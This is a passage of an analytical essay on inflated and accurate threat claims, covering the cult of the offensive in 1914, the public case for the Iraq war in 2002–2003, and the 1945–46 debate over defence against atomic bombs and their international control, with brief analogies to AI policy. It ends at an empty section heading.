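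Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. The subtraction is right, but the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out that attackers have to leave cover. If they need four minutes to cross a field, the 1,000 defenders fire 4,000 bullets at them at one shot a minute and 40,000 at ten, while the attackers can hardly aim as they run.

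### French and German war plans

Until 1911 France planned to meet a German attack with a moderate counteroffensive. That year its commander-in-chief, General Michel, proposed a defensive line along the Belgian border that would rely partly on reservists. Joseph Joffre and other senior officers opposed the idea, and Michel lost his post to Joffre. Joffre declared in 1912 that the army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". He later said that his only preconceived idea for his war plan, Plan XVII, was to attack with all his forces. Some French officers taught that attacking raised morale, and that high morale could overcome the defenders' firepower. In 1914 the main German attack came through Belgium, where Michel had proposed to defend.

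Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the General Staff until 1888, had planned to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became chief in 1891, abandoned this plan. Russia needed about two months to deploy fully, so he wanted most of the German army to march through Belgium, defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia.

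The German General Staff had reasons to doubt the Schlieffen Plan. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, reports that Schlieffen's own war games showed how France could defeat the attack by moving troops by rail, as Joffre eventually did. In 1912 the staff tested an all-out attack on Russia instead and concluded that France would break through in the west. The staff got this result by adding Belgian and Dutch troops to the attacking side and making the German defense unrealistically small. Earlier games had shown that even a small German force could hold off the French.

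In August 1914 Joffre's armies attacked in Lorraine and the Ardennes. Infantry in red trousers advanced over open ground against machine guns and heavy artillery. Historians usually put French deaths at about 27,000 on 22 August, the most the French army has ever suffered in a day, and at around 75,000 for the month. Some of the fighting on 22 August began when two advancing armies collided in fog, so the day was not a clean test of attack against a prepared defense.

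The other offensives failed too. Russia invaded East Prussia, and by the end of August the Germans had destroyed one of the two Russian armies there. In September the French and British stopped the main German advance on the Marne. Germany kept most of Belgium and a valuable part of northern France. Attacks could therefore still take territory, but they could not produce the quick victory the plans depended on. Van Evera thinks the German plan came close to succeeding only because the French rushed into Alsace-Lorraine instead of waiting.

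### Why general staffs preferred to attack

Snyder explains the preference for attack largely by its benefits to armies as organizations. An attacker chooses the time and place, so staff officers can work out the railway timetables years ahead and leave little to improvisation. An offensive plan also kept civilians out, because diplomats could do little once the trains were moving. When Chancellor Bülow learned that Schlieffen intended to violate Belgian neutrality, he deferred to him at once. An army that promises a short, cheap and decisive war is also easier to admire and fund than one that promises a long stalemate.

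In France the preference for attack was linked to a dispute about conscription. The Dreyfus affair, in which the army convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence and then resisted clearing him, had destroyed trust between officers and republican politicians. The politicians cut military service to two years. Both sides agreed that short-service soldiers were fit only for defense, so officers who wanted a longer-serving, more professional army had a reason to insist that France must attack. They got three-year service back in 1913.

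In Russia, Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while Mikhail Alekseev and most of the operational commanders wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the authority to choose between them, so Russia planned both attacks without enough troops for either.

Armies always want money and independence, so interest alone doesn't easily explain why France and Russia turned to the offensive only around 1911 and 1912. Snyder adds that civilian control had broken down, in a different way in each country. This fits the timing better, though Russia also had more to attack with as it recovered from its defeat by Japan. His explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied, because an officer can sincerely believe a doctrine that also protects his profession, and he is then less likely to look for evidence against it. The General Staff's handling of the 1912 war game is harder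 to excuse as sincere belief.

### How the belief could confirm itself

Van Evera describes how belief in attack can make rivals behave as each side fears. Applied to July 1914, the process runs like this:

1. Leaders believe that a small lead in assembling an army will win a lot of territory, so every day counts. Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost ten to twelve miles of France.
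2. They suspect that a rival could gain such a lead in secret. Austria had mobilized troops near the Russian border in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing.
3. They therefore prepare early and hide it. Russia began preliminary measures secretly on 25–26 July, and France tried to conceal its own.
4. The rival detects the preparations, often exaggerates them, and responds. Germany's response was especially dangerous because its plan required it to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège before Belgium could prepare a defense. For Germany, mobilizing therefore meant attacking.
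5. Each government can then point to the other's behavior as proof that it was right to hurry.

Secrecy also made the process harder to stop. The German army hid the Liège operation even from Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg. British leaders did not know that German mobilization meant war, so they saw less reason to restrain Russia.

A simple game shows how beliefs about attack affect the decision to go to war. According to Game Theory 101's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of World War I*, everyone preferred peace, but nobody was willing to wait for someone else to attack first. In the game, two states each choose whether to attack or wait. The table uses invented numbers to show what each choice is worth to the state that makes it.

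| | If the other state waits | If the other state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60 | 45 |
| Wait | 80 | 30 |

If a state is sure the other will wait, it should wait too, because peace is worth 80 and striking first only 60. If it is sure the other will attack, it should attack, because 45 is better than 30. In between, let p be the probability that the other attacks. Attacking is the better choice when

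45p + 60(1 − p) > 30p + 80(1 − p),

which means when p is above 20/35, or about 57%. A state has to be fairly sure that war is coming before it attacks.

Now suppose its generals persuade it that striking first is worth 75 and being struck first only 15. The threshold falls to 5/35, or about 14%, though the actual payoffs haven't changed. A state that sees a 20% chance of attack would have waited before, but now it attacks. If both states reason this way, each ends up with 45 instead of 80.

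A mistake by only one state can lead the other to strike first. Even if the second state knows the true values, it may also know what the first believes and conclude that the first is more than 57% likely to attack.

July 1914 seems to fit this game only in part. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". He calculates that governments detected most of each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so moving first could gain two to four days at most. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep general mobilization quiet for a while, but the next morning the German ambassador reportedly came to his ministry with one of the red posters that announced it. Snyder doubts that any army thought a two-day lead would win the war, since all of them assembled their troops far enough from the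 border to avoid a surprise, but he does think Russia worried that Germany would strike France first.

His case is stronger for preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its position to worsen. In the example, suppose a state expects its rival to grow stronger and so values continued peace at 70. If it values striking first at 75, it should attack even if it is certain that its rival will wait.

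Moltke the Younger, the German chief of staff, reasoned much like this. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years. According to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke told him in May 1914 that Germany should provoke a war soon, while it could still win. Van Evera argues that a larger Russian army frightened German leaders so much only because they assumed it could conquer Germany. Germany's own buildup after 1912 had also provoked larger ones in Russia and France.

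### Allies, war aims and a long war

Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, agreed that rapid offensives left diplomats too little time, but he thought the generals had a better reason for planning them than faith in the offensive, because they had allies to protect. If Russia had stayed behind its own border, Germany could have concentrated on France and then turned east. Danilov's career supports this. He doubted that Russia could match Germany, and in 1910 he drew up a purely defensive plan. By 1913 he was planning to attack Germany because he feared that France would otherwise collapse.

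In his later work Van Evera conceded that a country may need offensive forces to defend its allies. But how soon it has to use them depends on how long the ally can hold out alone. If Russian and French leaders had trusted the defense, Russia could have taken more time to prepare its attack. Sagan therefore gives a good reason for planning some offensives, but not for planning two at once or launching them so quickly.

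Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, challenges the thesis in its most important case, Germany. He argues from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and expected it to be long and bloody. In his view, they did not misjudge modern weapons or attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* supports part of this, citing military journals as evidence that most experts before 1914 understood what greater firepower would do. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes an increasingly fatalistic General Staff and a Moltke full of doubts. It also treats Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired general whom Van Evera often quotes, as unrepresentative of the military leadership.

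Some of Van Evera's evidence for German confidence is weak. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but rulers tend to reassure troops in this way. A Bavarian diplomat's report that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks is better evidence, though secondhand.

Van Evera had already acknowledged that many officers knew defenders would have the advantage on the battlefield. These officers denied that this would decide the war as a whole. Bernhardi, for instance, wrote that defense was the stronger form of fighting but that attack was far superior in the conduct of a war. Lieber's evidence that officers understood machine guns is therefore not enough to refute Van Evera. His evidence that they expected a long war is a stronger objection, because someone who expects years of slaughter does not think conquest is easy. But such a person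 could still think an early attack offered the best chance of winning, and German plans continued to depend on a powerful opening offensive.

The dispute over German aims goes back to the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued in the 1960s that German leaders had deliberately risked or sought a major war to gain power. John Röhl, who takes a similar view, argues in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) that Germany decided in late 1912 to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia. In his account, only the threat of British intervention held Germany back.

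Van Evera replies that his conclusion holds whether or not Germany was aggressive. If it was, belief in easy conquest made expansion look both necessary and possible. If it was not, the same belief explains why the 1914 crisis got out of control. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the thesis hard to refute. Leaders who wanted to dominate Europe might have chosen offensive plans for that reason, in which case their belief in easy conquest would be a result of the policy rather than its cause.

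He also acknowledges that German officials sometimes used security as a pretext. In 1910 the diplomat Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who soon became foreign secretary, privately admitted that if Germany did not start a war, nobody else would. Much of the public believed what it heard, that Germany's existence was in danger. In securitization theory's terms, the securitizing move succeeded even though some officials doubted the threat. Some of them later felt trapped by the result. Admiral von Müller recalled that nationalist groups had stirred up public opinion so much that it pressed the government to act aggressively in July 1914.

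### How much of the thesis survives

There is good evidence that the continental armies planned to attack from the start, that professional interests encouraged this, and that the offensives of 1914 failed with enormous losses. There is also fairly good evidence that fear of losing days hurried Russia and France. The claim that Germany stumbled into war out of fear has held up much less well. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose argument H-Diplo/ISSF summarizes, doubts that military pressure overwhelmed diplomacy. He is astonished by how little thought governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement, which suggests that mobilization did not disrupt much serious work toward one.

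Generalizing from 1914 is also risky. Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that scholars cannot fairly test a theory on the case that inspired it, and this war inspired much of offense-defense theory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) compares the claim that offensive advantages cause war with the wider European record and finds "decidedly mixed" support. In the claim's favor, the major powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest so dangerous, and neighbors fight more often than distant states, though neighbors also have more to fight about.

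Van Evera later argued that beliefs about the balance have larger effects than the balance itself, and that offense dominance is more often imagined than real. The game shows how a mistaken belief could start a war between states that both prefer peace. The same logic would apply to governments that believe a short lead in AI would be decisive. But the game cannot show that the governments of 1914 preferred peace. Van Evera claimed in his 1984 article that without the cult of the offensive, the Austro-Serbian quarrel would probably have been a minor and soon forgotten disturbance. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, because by his own account Germany also wanted a wider empire, and both Germany and Austria wanted a confrontation in July 1914.

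## Iraqi weapons and the failure of public debate, 2002–2003

The war plans of 1914 were secret, so few people outside the general staffs could have found the mistakes in them. A modern democracy that wants to start a war usually has to argue for it in public, so many scholars expect democracies to be better at rejecting inflated threats. Voters pay the taxes that fund a war, and some of them die in it, so they have a reason to listen when journalists, independent experts or opposition politicians point out that the evidence is weak. Political scientists call this process the marketplace of ideas.

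In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) tried to explain why public debate failed over Iraq. In 2002 and early 2003, President George W. Bush's administration claimed that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons, was close to having nuclear ones, was cooperating with al-Qaeda and could not be deterred from attacking Americans. Almost none of this proved true. Kaufmann argues that the information needed to refute nearly all of it was available before the war. He makes a partial exception for chemical and biological weapons, which are easier to hide. Many independent experts thought Iraq probably had active chemical and biological programs, so the officials' fault there was claiming to be certain.

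### Why deterrence had to fail

Before 2002, American officials mostly treated Iraq as a containable danger to its neighbors. Condoleezza Rice, who later became Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction because their use would bring "national obliteration". A credible threat of retaliation made it unnecessary to intercept every missile or smuggled vial, which nobody could do.

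The administration had to explain why the threat of retaliation would no longer protect Americans. It argued that Hussein was reckless enough to attack anyway, and that he might give a weapon to terrorists, who have no country to retaliate against. If either was true, the only protection was to remove him before he had the weapons. This argument ruled out every milder remedy, as the claim that "no defense is possible" does in arguments about AI attack. Bush added that the first certain proof of an Iraqi nuclear weapon might be its use, which made waiting for better evidence look dangerous too.

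Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, made the most influential case that Hussein was reckless, and at least ten members of Congress cited him. He relied on seven decisions that Hussein made or allegedly made between 1974 and 1993. In January 1991, for example, the first President Bush warned Iraq not to use chemical weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq burned the oil fields, and Pollack inferred that Hussein had been willing to risk nuclear retaliation. But Iraq did not use its chemical weapons. James Baker, then secretary of state, later said that the threat had covered only chemical weapons, which would mean that deterrence worked.

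Kaufmann's conclusion that Hussein was careful about risk is generous, given that he misjudged both Iran in 1980 and the United States in 1990. A leader who badly wants to survive can still be hard to deter if he misreads other countries. However, the United States had not said in 1990 that it would fight for Kuwait, but Hussein could hardly have doubted that it would respond to a nuclear attack on its own cities.

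There was even less evidence for the terrorist connection. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had an agent in the leadership of Ansar al-Islam, a mainly Kurdish group. But the group wanted to overthrow Hussein and operated in a part of Iraq he did not control. A captured al-Qaeda planner had told interrogators that al-Qaeda's leaders had discussed working with Hussein and rejected the idea. In October 2002 the CIA told the Senate that Hussein was unlikely to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, but that he might become less cautious if he decided he could no longer prevent an American attack. By that assessment, invading Iraq to keep these weapons from terrorists could lead Hussein to supply them.

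### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a large number of high-strength aluminum tubes. Uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and one way to do this is to spin uranium gas in centrifuges. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the CIA concluded in April 2001 that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. Its experts came to think Iraq wanted the tubes for ordinary artillery rockets.

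The physical evidence favored the Department of Energy's view. Iraq had given up on the tubes' alloy as a centrifuge material before 1991, and their coating suited rockets but not centrifuges. The tubes also matched parts for a weapon Iraq had used for about fifteen years. By Kaufmann's figure, Iraq ordered 120,000 tubes. Its largest planned centrifuge plant before 1991 would have had 1,000 machines, so at one tube per machine the order was enough for 120 such plants.

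| Date | Source | Account of the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2002 | Rice on CNN | "Only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" |
| 1 October 2002 | Classified National Intelligence Estimate | Most agencies say centrifuges; the Energy and State Departments dissent |
| 4 October 2002 | Public CIA paper based on the estimate | Most specialists say centrifuges; "some" say conventional weapons |
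| 28 January 2003 | Bush's State of the Union address | Suitable for nuclear weapons production; no mention of a dispute |
| 5 February 2003 | Powell at the United Nations | Experts disagree, but most American ones say centrifuges |
| 7 March 2003 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Highly unlikely that Iraq could use them in centrifuges |
| September 2004 | Final report of the Iraq Survey Group | Best explained by rocket production |

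The Iraq Survey Group was the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion. It found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

Kaufmann wrongly writes that CIA analysts had rejected the centrifuge theory along with the other two agencies. The CIA was the theory's main supporter, and the error makes the case look more like simple deception than it was. The two dissenting agencies also disagreed about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted it, while the Department of Energy thought it was, for reasons other than the tubes.

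The administration kept the details of these dissents classified until July 2003, months after the invasion. The public CIA paper mentioned that "some" specialists disagreed but omitted that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. Secrecy does not fully explain why the claim survived, however. On 13 September 2002, the New York Times reported a dispute among government experts. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted, although reportedly no more than six senators read beyond its summary.

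### Why scrutiny failed

Kaufmann first blames the shift in debate from containing Iraq to preventing an attack on the United States. He draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political scientist William Riker, who showed how a losing side can win by changing the main question. Suppose 65 of 100 legislators think containment works and 35 want to overthrow Hussein. The debate then turns to whether Iraq might attack American cities, and 25 of the 65 decide that even a small chance is intolerable. Now 60 support war, although the 25 still think containment protects Iraq's neighbors.

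The White House also controlled the intelligence. Kaufmann reports that it published favorable analyses while keeping secret forty caveats and dissents in the October estimate. It promoted claims from Iraqi exiles who stood to gain from Hussein's fall, and a new Pentagon office passed unverified reports directly to senior officials. Dozens of intelligence officials, most of them speaking anonymously, complained to reporters of pressure to reach the conclusions the administration wanted. The Senate committee, however, found no evidence in 2004 that officials had coerced analysts into changing their judgments about Iraqi weapons. Both accounts could be true, because analysts who know what their superiors want to hear may adjust their judgments without being coerced.

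Presidents also have more authority in foreign policy than in domestic policy, where Congress, the courts and other institutions are better able to challenge them. When the IAEA found no nuclear program, Vice President Dick Cheney said the agency was wrong and had a history of underestimating Iraq. In a December 2002 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans said they would take the administration's word and 36% the inspectors'. Officials could also keep repeating a discredited claim. The FBI and CIA concluded that a reported meeting in Prague between a September 11 hijacker and an Iraqi agent had not taken place, but months later Cheney called the report credible.

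Press scrutiny was weak, though not absent. The media watchdog FAIR counted 393 sources in two weeks of television news about Iraq in early 2003. More than half were American officials, and only 4% were Americans who expressed skepticism. In October 2002, three newspaper reporters described intelligence officials who felt pressure from the Pentagon to "cook the intelligence books". But reporters could not easily keep such a story in the news when few prominent politicians would take it up. According to Kaufmann, none of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended hearings on Iraq between July and October questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat.

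The attacks of September 2001 made another attack easier to imagine, and frightened people may be less skeptical of anyone who promises safety. But support for invading Iraq fell from as high as 74% in November 2001 to about 50% in August 2002, so the shock was wearing off before the administration's main public campaign began. Kaufmann leaves open whether the war required that shock.

### Accepting the threat and accepting the war

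By March 2003 support for an invasion had risen to 66%. Support for invading without allies or United Nations approval had grown more, from 20% in June 2002 to 55%. Kaufmann credits the administration's campaign, but the second figure had already reached 45% in a poll of 19–21 August 2002, before Cheney opened the campaign with a speech on 26 August. Officials had already been talking about Iraq for months, and the polls may have worded their questions differently, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the campaign changed public opinion.

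The evidence that Americans accepted the threat is stronger. In late 2002, between 70% and 90% told pollsters that Hussein would sooner or later attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. On 10 and 11 October, Congress authorized Bush to use force, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Many supporters named the nuclear threat as a main reason. Others said they wanted to strengthen Bush's position at the United Nations, so not all who voted for the authorization were voting for war.

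Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, makes a similar distinction in his study of Britain. In the identification stage, the public can give a leader moral support by accepting that something is a security threat. In the mobilization stage, Parliament gives formal support by accepting the extraordinary means of dealing with it. Roe considers the formal support more important. A securitizing move can therefore succeed at the first stage and fail at the second, when people agree that a danger is real but reject the remedy.

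Many British voters thought Hussein was dangerous but opposed invading without a new United Nations resolution. On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons rejected, by 396 votes to 217, an amendment saying that the case for war was not yet established. It then approved the use of force by 412 to 149. Tony Blair needed the Commons' approval much more than the public's, though he could not be sure of getting it. He had Conservative support, but 139 Labour members backed the amendment.

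Germany had access to much of the same information as Britain but stayed out of the war. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024) attributes the difference largely to the choices of Blair and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. Voters mattered too, since Schröder had won a close election in September 2002 after promising that Germany would not take part.

### Deception, error or pressure

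Kaufmann thinks that officials chose intelligence for its political usefulness. The political scientist Robert Jervis put more weight on honest error by the intelligence agencies in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), a review of the official inquiries. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, and Hussein had obstructed inspectors even though this greatly harmed his country, which seemed senseless if he had nothing to hide. Analysts started from the plausible belief that Iraq was still hiding weapons programs and read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made them less certain, but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

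The history of the tubes partly supports him. The CIA adopted the centrifuge theory five months before the September 11 attacks, so the later campaign for war cannot have produced it. French and German intelligence services also suspected that Iraq possessed banned weapons, although their governments opposed the invasion.

But the analysts' honest mistake does not clear the officials who used it. Jervis himself, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, wrote that the intelligence failure "was not responsible for the invasion", because the administration had already chosen its policy. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* adds that the publicity campaign began before the October estimate was written, and that neither Bush nor Rice read all of it at the time. The estimate contradicted them on deterrence, since it rated an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United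 States as unlikely.

In 2008 the Senate committee compared leaders' statements with the intelligence they had. It found that their statements about a nuclear program generally matched the agencies' estimates but left out substantial disagreements among the agencies. It also found that the intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. Mistaken intelligence therefore explains much of the nuclear claim but very little of the al-Qaeda claim. It also doesn't explain why leaders left out the disagreements.

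Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz, in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007), ask why leading Democrats put up so little resistance to the Iraq war. Their answer is rhetorical coercion, in which a speaker leaves opponents without any reply that the audience would accept as legitimate, so they give in without being persuaded. Most Democrats had accepted Bush's description of September 11 as the start of a war between good and evil, and politicians of both parties had called Hussein evil for years. That made it hard to argue that Hussein would behave prudently. Leading Democrats complained instead about the lack of allies or United Nations approval, and did not dispute the threat itself.

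Krebs had already debated this with Kaufmann in *Selling the Market Short* (2005). According to Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible* (2005), he held that the opposition could not have won once the administration had decided on war. Not all opponents were silenced, since 126 of the 207 House Democrats who voted opposed the authorization. Rhetorical coercion fits the party's leaders and presidential hopefuls better than its ordinary members. In Britain, Robin Cook resigned from the Cabinet and told the Commons that containment had worked and that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense. He had a usable argument and still lost, so a lack of arguments cannot fully explain the outcome in Britain.

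The best evidence of deception, as opposed to error or rhetorical pressure, is a record of what a speaker knew before making a claim. In October 2002 the CIA persuaded the White House to cut from a speech the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Bush included the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003 and attributed it to the British government. Kaufmann reports that a White House aide had suggested the attribution after a CIA expert refused to vouch for the story. This is good evidence that someone in the White House knew the claim was doubtful, although Britain stood by it.

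A motive is weaker evidence that officials lied. Scholars still disagree over whether the administration mainly wanted security from terrorism or American dominance (Stieb 2023), but officials with either aim could have believed what they said. They may also have deceived themselves. According to Krebs and Lobasz, the strategist Lawrence Freedman holds that the administration "hoodwinked" itself.

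If officials sincerely believed a false claim, their private documents should match their speeches, and they should have taken burdensome precautions. American troops entered Iraq with chemical protection suits, which are hot and awkward to fight in. This suggests that commanders really expected chemical weapons, but it is not evidence of what anyone believed about a nuclear program.

If legislators supported the war in public but doubted the threat in private, that would be evidence of rhetorical pressure. Letters and notes from 2002 would be better evidence than memoirs, because many politicians had reason to remember doubts once the war went badly. Researchers could also compare Democrats who faced close elections with similar ones who were retiring or held safe seats. If those at less electoral risk opposed the war much more often, that would suggest pressure, while similar voting in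 both groups would suggest that the administration had persuaded them.

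## Atomic weapons after 1945: a case in which the claim was largely true

Historians study the forecasts about the bomber, the missile gap and Iraq largely because they failed. Someone who knew only those cases might conclude that people who call an attack unstoppable usually exaggerate, so a fair comparison needs at least one alarm that was sound. In 1945 and 1946, American scientists and strategists said that nothing could protect a city from atomic bombs. Eighty years later, no country has shown that it could stop a large nuclear attack.

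### Why scientists saw no defense

On 13 November 1945, scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium for the bomb, warned that other nations would have atomic weapons and that "there is no defense against them". They wanted international control "with teeth in it", according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World*. Two days later, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there could be "no adequate military defense" and that no nation could keep a monopoly (Truman Library, 1945). Only three weeks earlier, Truman had told Congress that every new weapon eventually brings some defense against it.

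The scientists took their case to the public in March 1946 with *One World or None*, a one-dollar book that sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A review in Time's *Science* section reported that none of the 17 contributors believed in an effective defense. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe expected that almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five years, without stealing any secrets. Edward Condon, another physicist, feared that saboteurs would hide bombs in American cities, and thought only a police state tighter than any in history could guard against this.

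Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, wrote the book's chapter on defense. Ivan Getting, who had helped develop the radar that defended London, told Harvard scientists that the chance of an adequate defense was vanishingly small (The Harvard Crimson, 1945). Radar engineers had good reason to promote radar, so their pessimism is better evidence than a bomber general's.

The political scientist Bernard Brodie explained the reasoning in a February 1946 draft for *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). A city under attack had always survived by stopping some of the missiles and absorbing the rest. On 28 August 1944, British defenders shot down 97 of the 101 V-1 flying bombs that approached England. London could absorb the other four, but it could not have absorbed four atomic bombs, so an effective defense against atomic bombs would have to stop every one.

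If a defense has a 96% chance of stopping each missile, about the rate on that August day, and each attempt is independent, it has a 66% chance of stopping all of ten missiles but less than a 2% chance of stopping all of a hundred. To have an even chance of stopping all hundred, it would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one.

Admiral Chester Nimitz objected that people had always found a defense against a new weapon. Brodie replied that most such defenses only make a weapon less effective. After the First World War, the British thought they had a complete answer to the submarine, but German submarines sank over 23 million tons of shipping in the Second. He also pointed out that scientists had agreed the bomb was possible long before anyone built it, and that they had reached no similar agreement about a way to stop it.

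Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer who campaigned for air power, was unconvinced and titled a chapter of his later book "Atomic Hysteria and Common Sense" (Seversky, *Air Power*).

### What happened to the prediction

Missile defense has improved greatly since 1946, but so have the weapons it must stop. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited both superpowers to a few interceptors, and the United States closed its only site within months of finishing it. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed judging any future shield by whether adding to it cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. No American system has met that test against the Soviet or Russian arsenal. The 44 interceptors that the United States had in Alaska and California by 2017 were meant to stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea, while Russia has more than 1,500 warheads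 ready to launch.

The record of missile defense is not a pure test of the technology, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited both sides' defenses for thirty years. But both sides accepted the limits partly because each expected that more defense would only lead the other to build more missiles.

The scientists were less accurate about what would follow. They titled their book *One World or None*, but the world has stayed divided and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of this restraint. People can therefore live for a long time with a weapon that nobody can defend against.

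The peace may also owe something to luck. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would still be 44%. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that reliance on nuclear weapons leads to catastrophe in the long run, which the record so far can neither confirm nor refute.

### An international monopoly

If no defense was possible, governments had to keep anyone from using the bomb. A promise not to build it would be fragile, because the more countries kept the promise, the more a cheat would gain. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a way around this problem. The consultants who wrote it included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The report is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal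 report, after the officials who oversaw it.

As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe it, the plan worked like this:

1. A new United Nations authority would own and run all uranium mining and every activity that could lead to a bomb.
2. Countries could still do research and run power plants, using material that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons.
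3. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would have a large head start.
4. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Inspectors would no longer have to guess whether a national enrichment plant was peaceful, because any such plant would break the rules. But the plan had a technical flaw. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, no treatment can really make nuclear fuel useless for weapons, though people at the time believed one could.

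Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step before he took the plan to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union would have revealed valuable secrets while the United States still had all its bombs and could back out. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and keep the veto, which would have shifted the first big risk to the United States.

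In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet consent, the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

### A national monopoly

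While those talks went on, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave the government a monopoly over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, which bombs require. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the law also continued the Manhattan Project's rigid wartime controls on information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information about atomic weapons and material from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. Most other government information became secret only if an official decided to classify it.

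Congress passed the law after months of open debate, so it was not an extraordinary measure in the theory's sense. But it put an entire technology under state ownership in peacetime and made secrecy the default for a branch of science.

Secrecy also divided allies. Britain had merged its bomb program into the American one and expected to share the results. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper account in Papers Past, reports that Britain wanted either bombs or the data to start making its own, and that talks deadlocked on 15 April 1946. After the act closed off most cooperation, Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

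The same belief about defense had therefore led to two proposals for concentrated control. They took opposite positions on who should hold the technology, and the physics gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Why the national version won

Nathan Sears argues that describing the danger in national terms prevailed over describing it as a danger to humanity. His dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three influences on the outcome: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have the most influence, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these favor the national description, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

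This fits the American side fairly well. The declaration of November 1945 spoke for "the whole civilized world", and Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. In the seven months between the two statements, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran had made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than the bomb.

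The historian Waqar Zaidi, writing with Allan Dafoe, thinks that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, while the Soviets wanted both propaganda and information about the American program. On this account, better language about humanity would not have saved the plan.

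The Soviet side is harder for Sears to explain. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's own summary of the 2026 article, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, the national description had no competing description to displace in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that there is much less historical work on Soviet decisions than on American ones, so this account could change.

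### What the American monopoly achieved and cost

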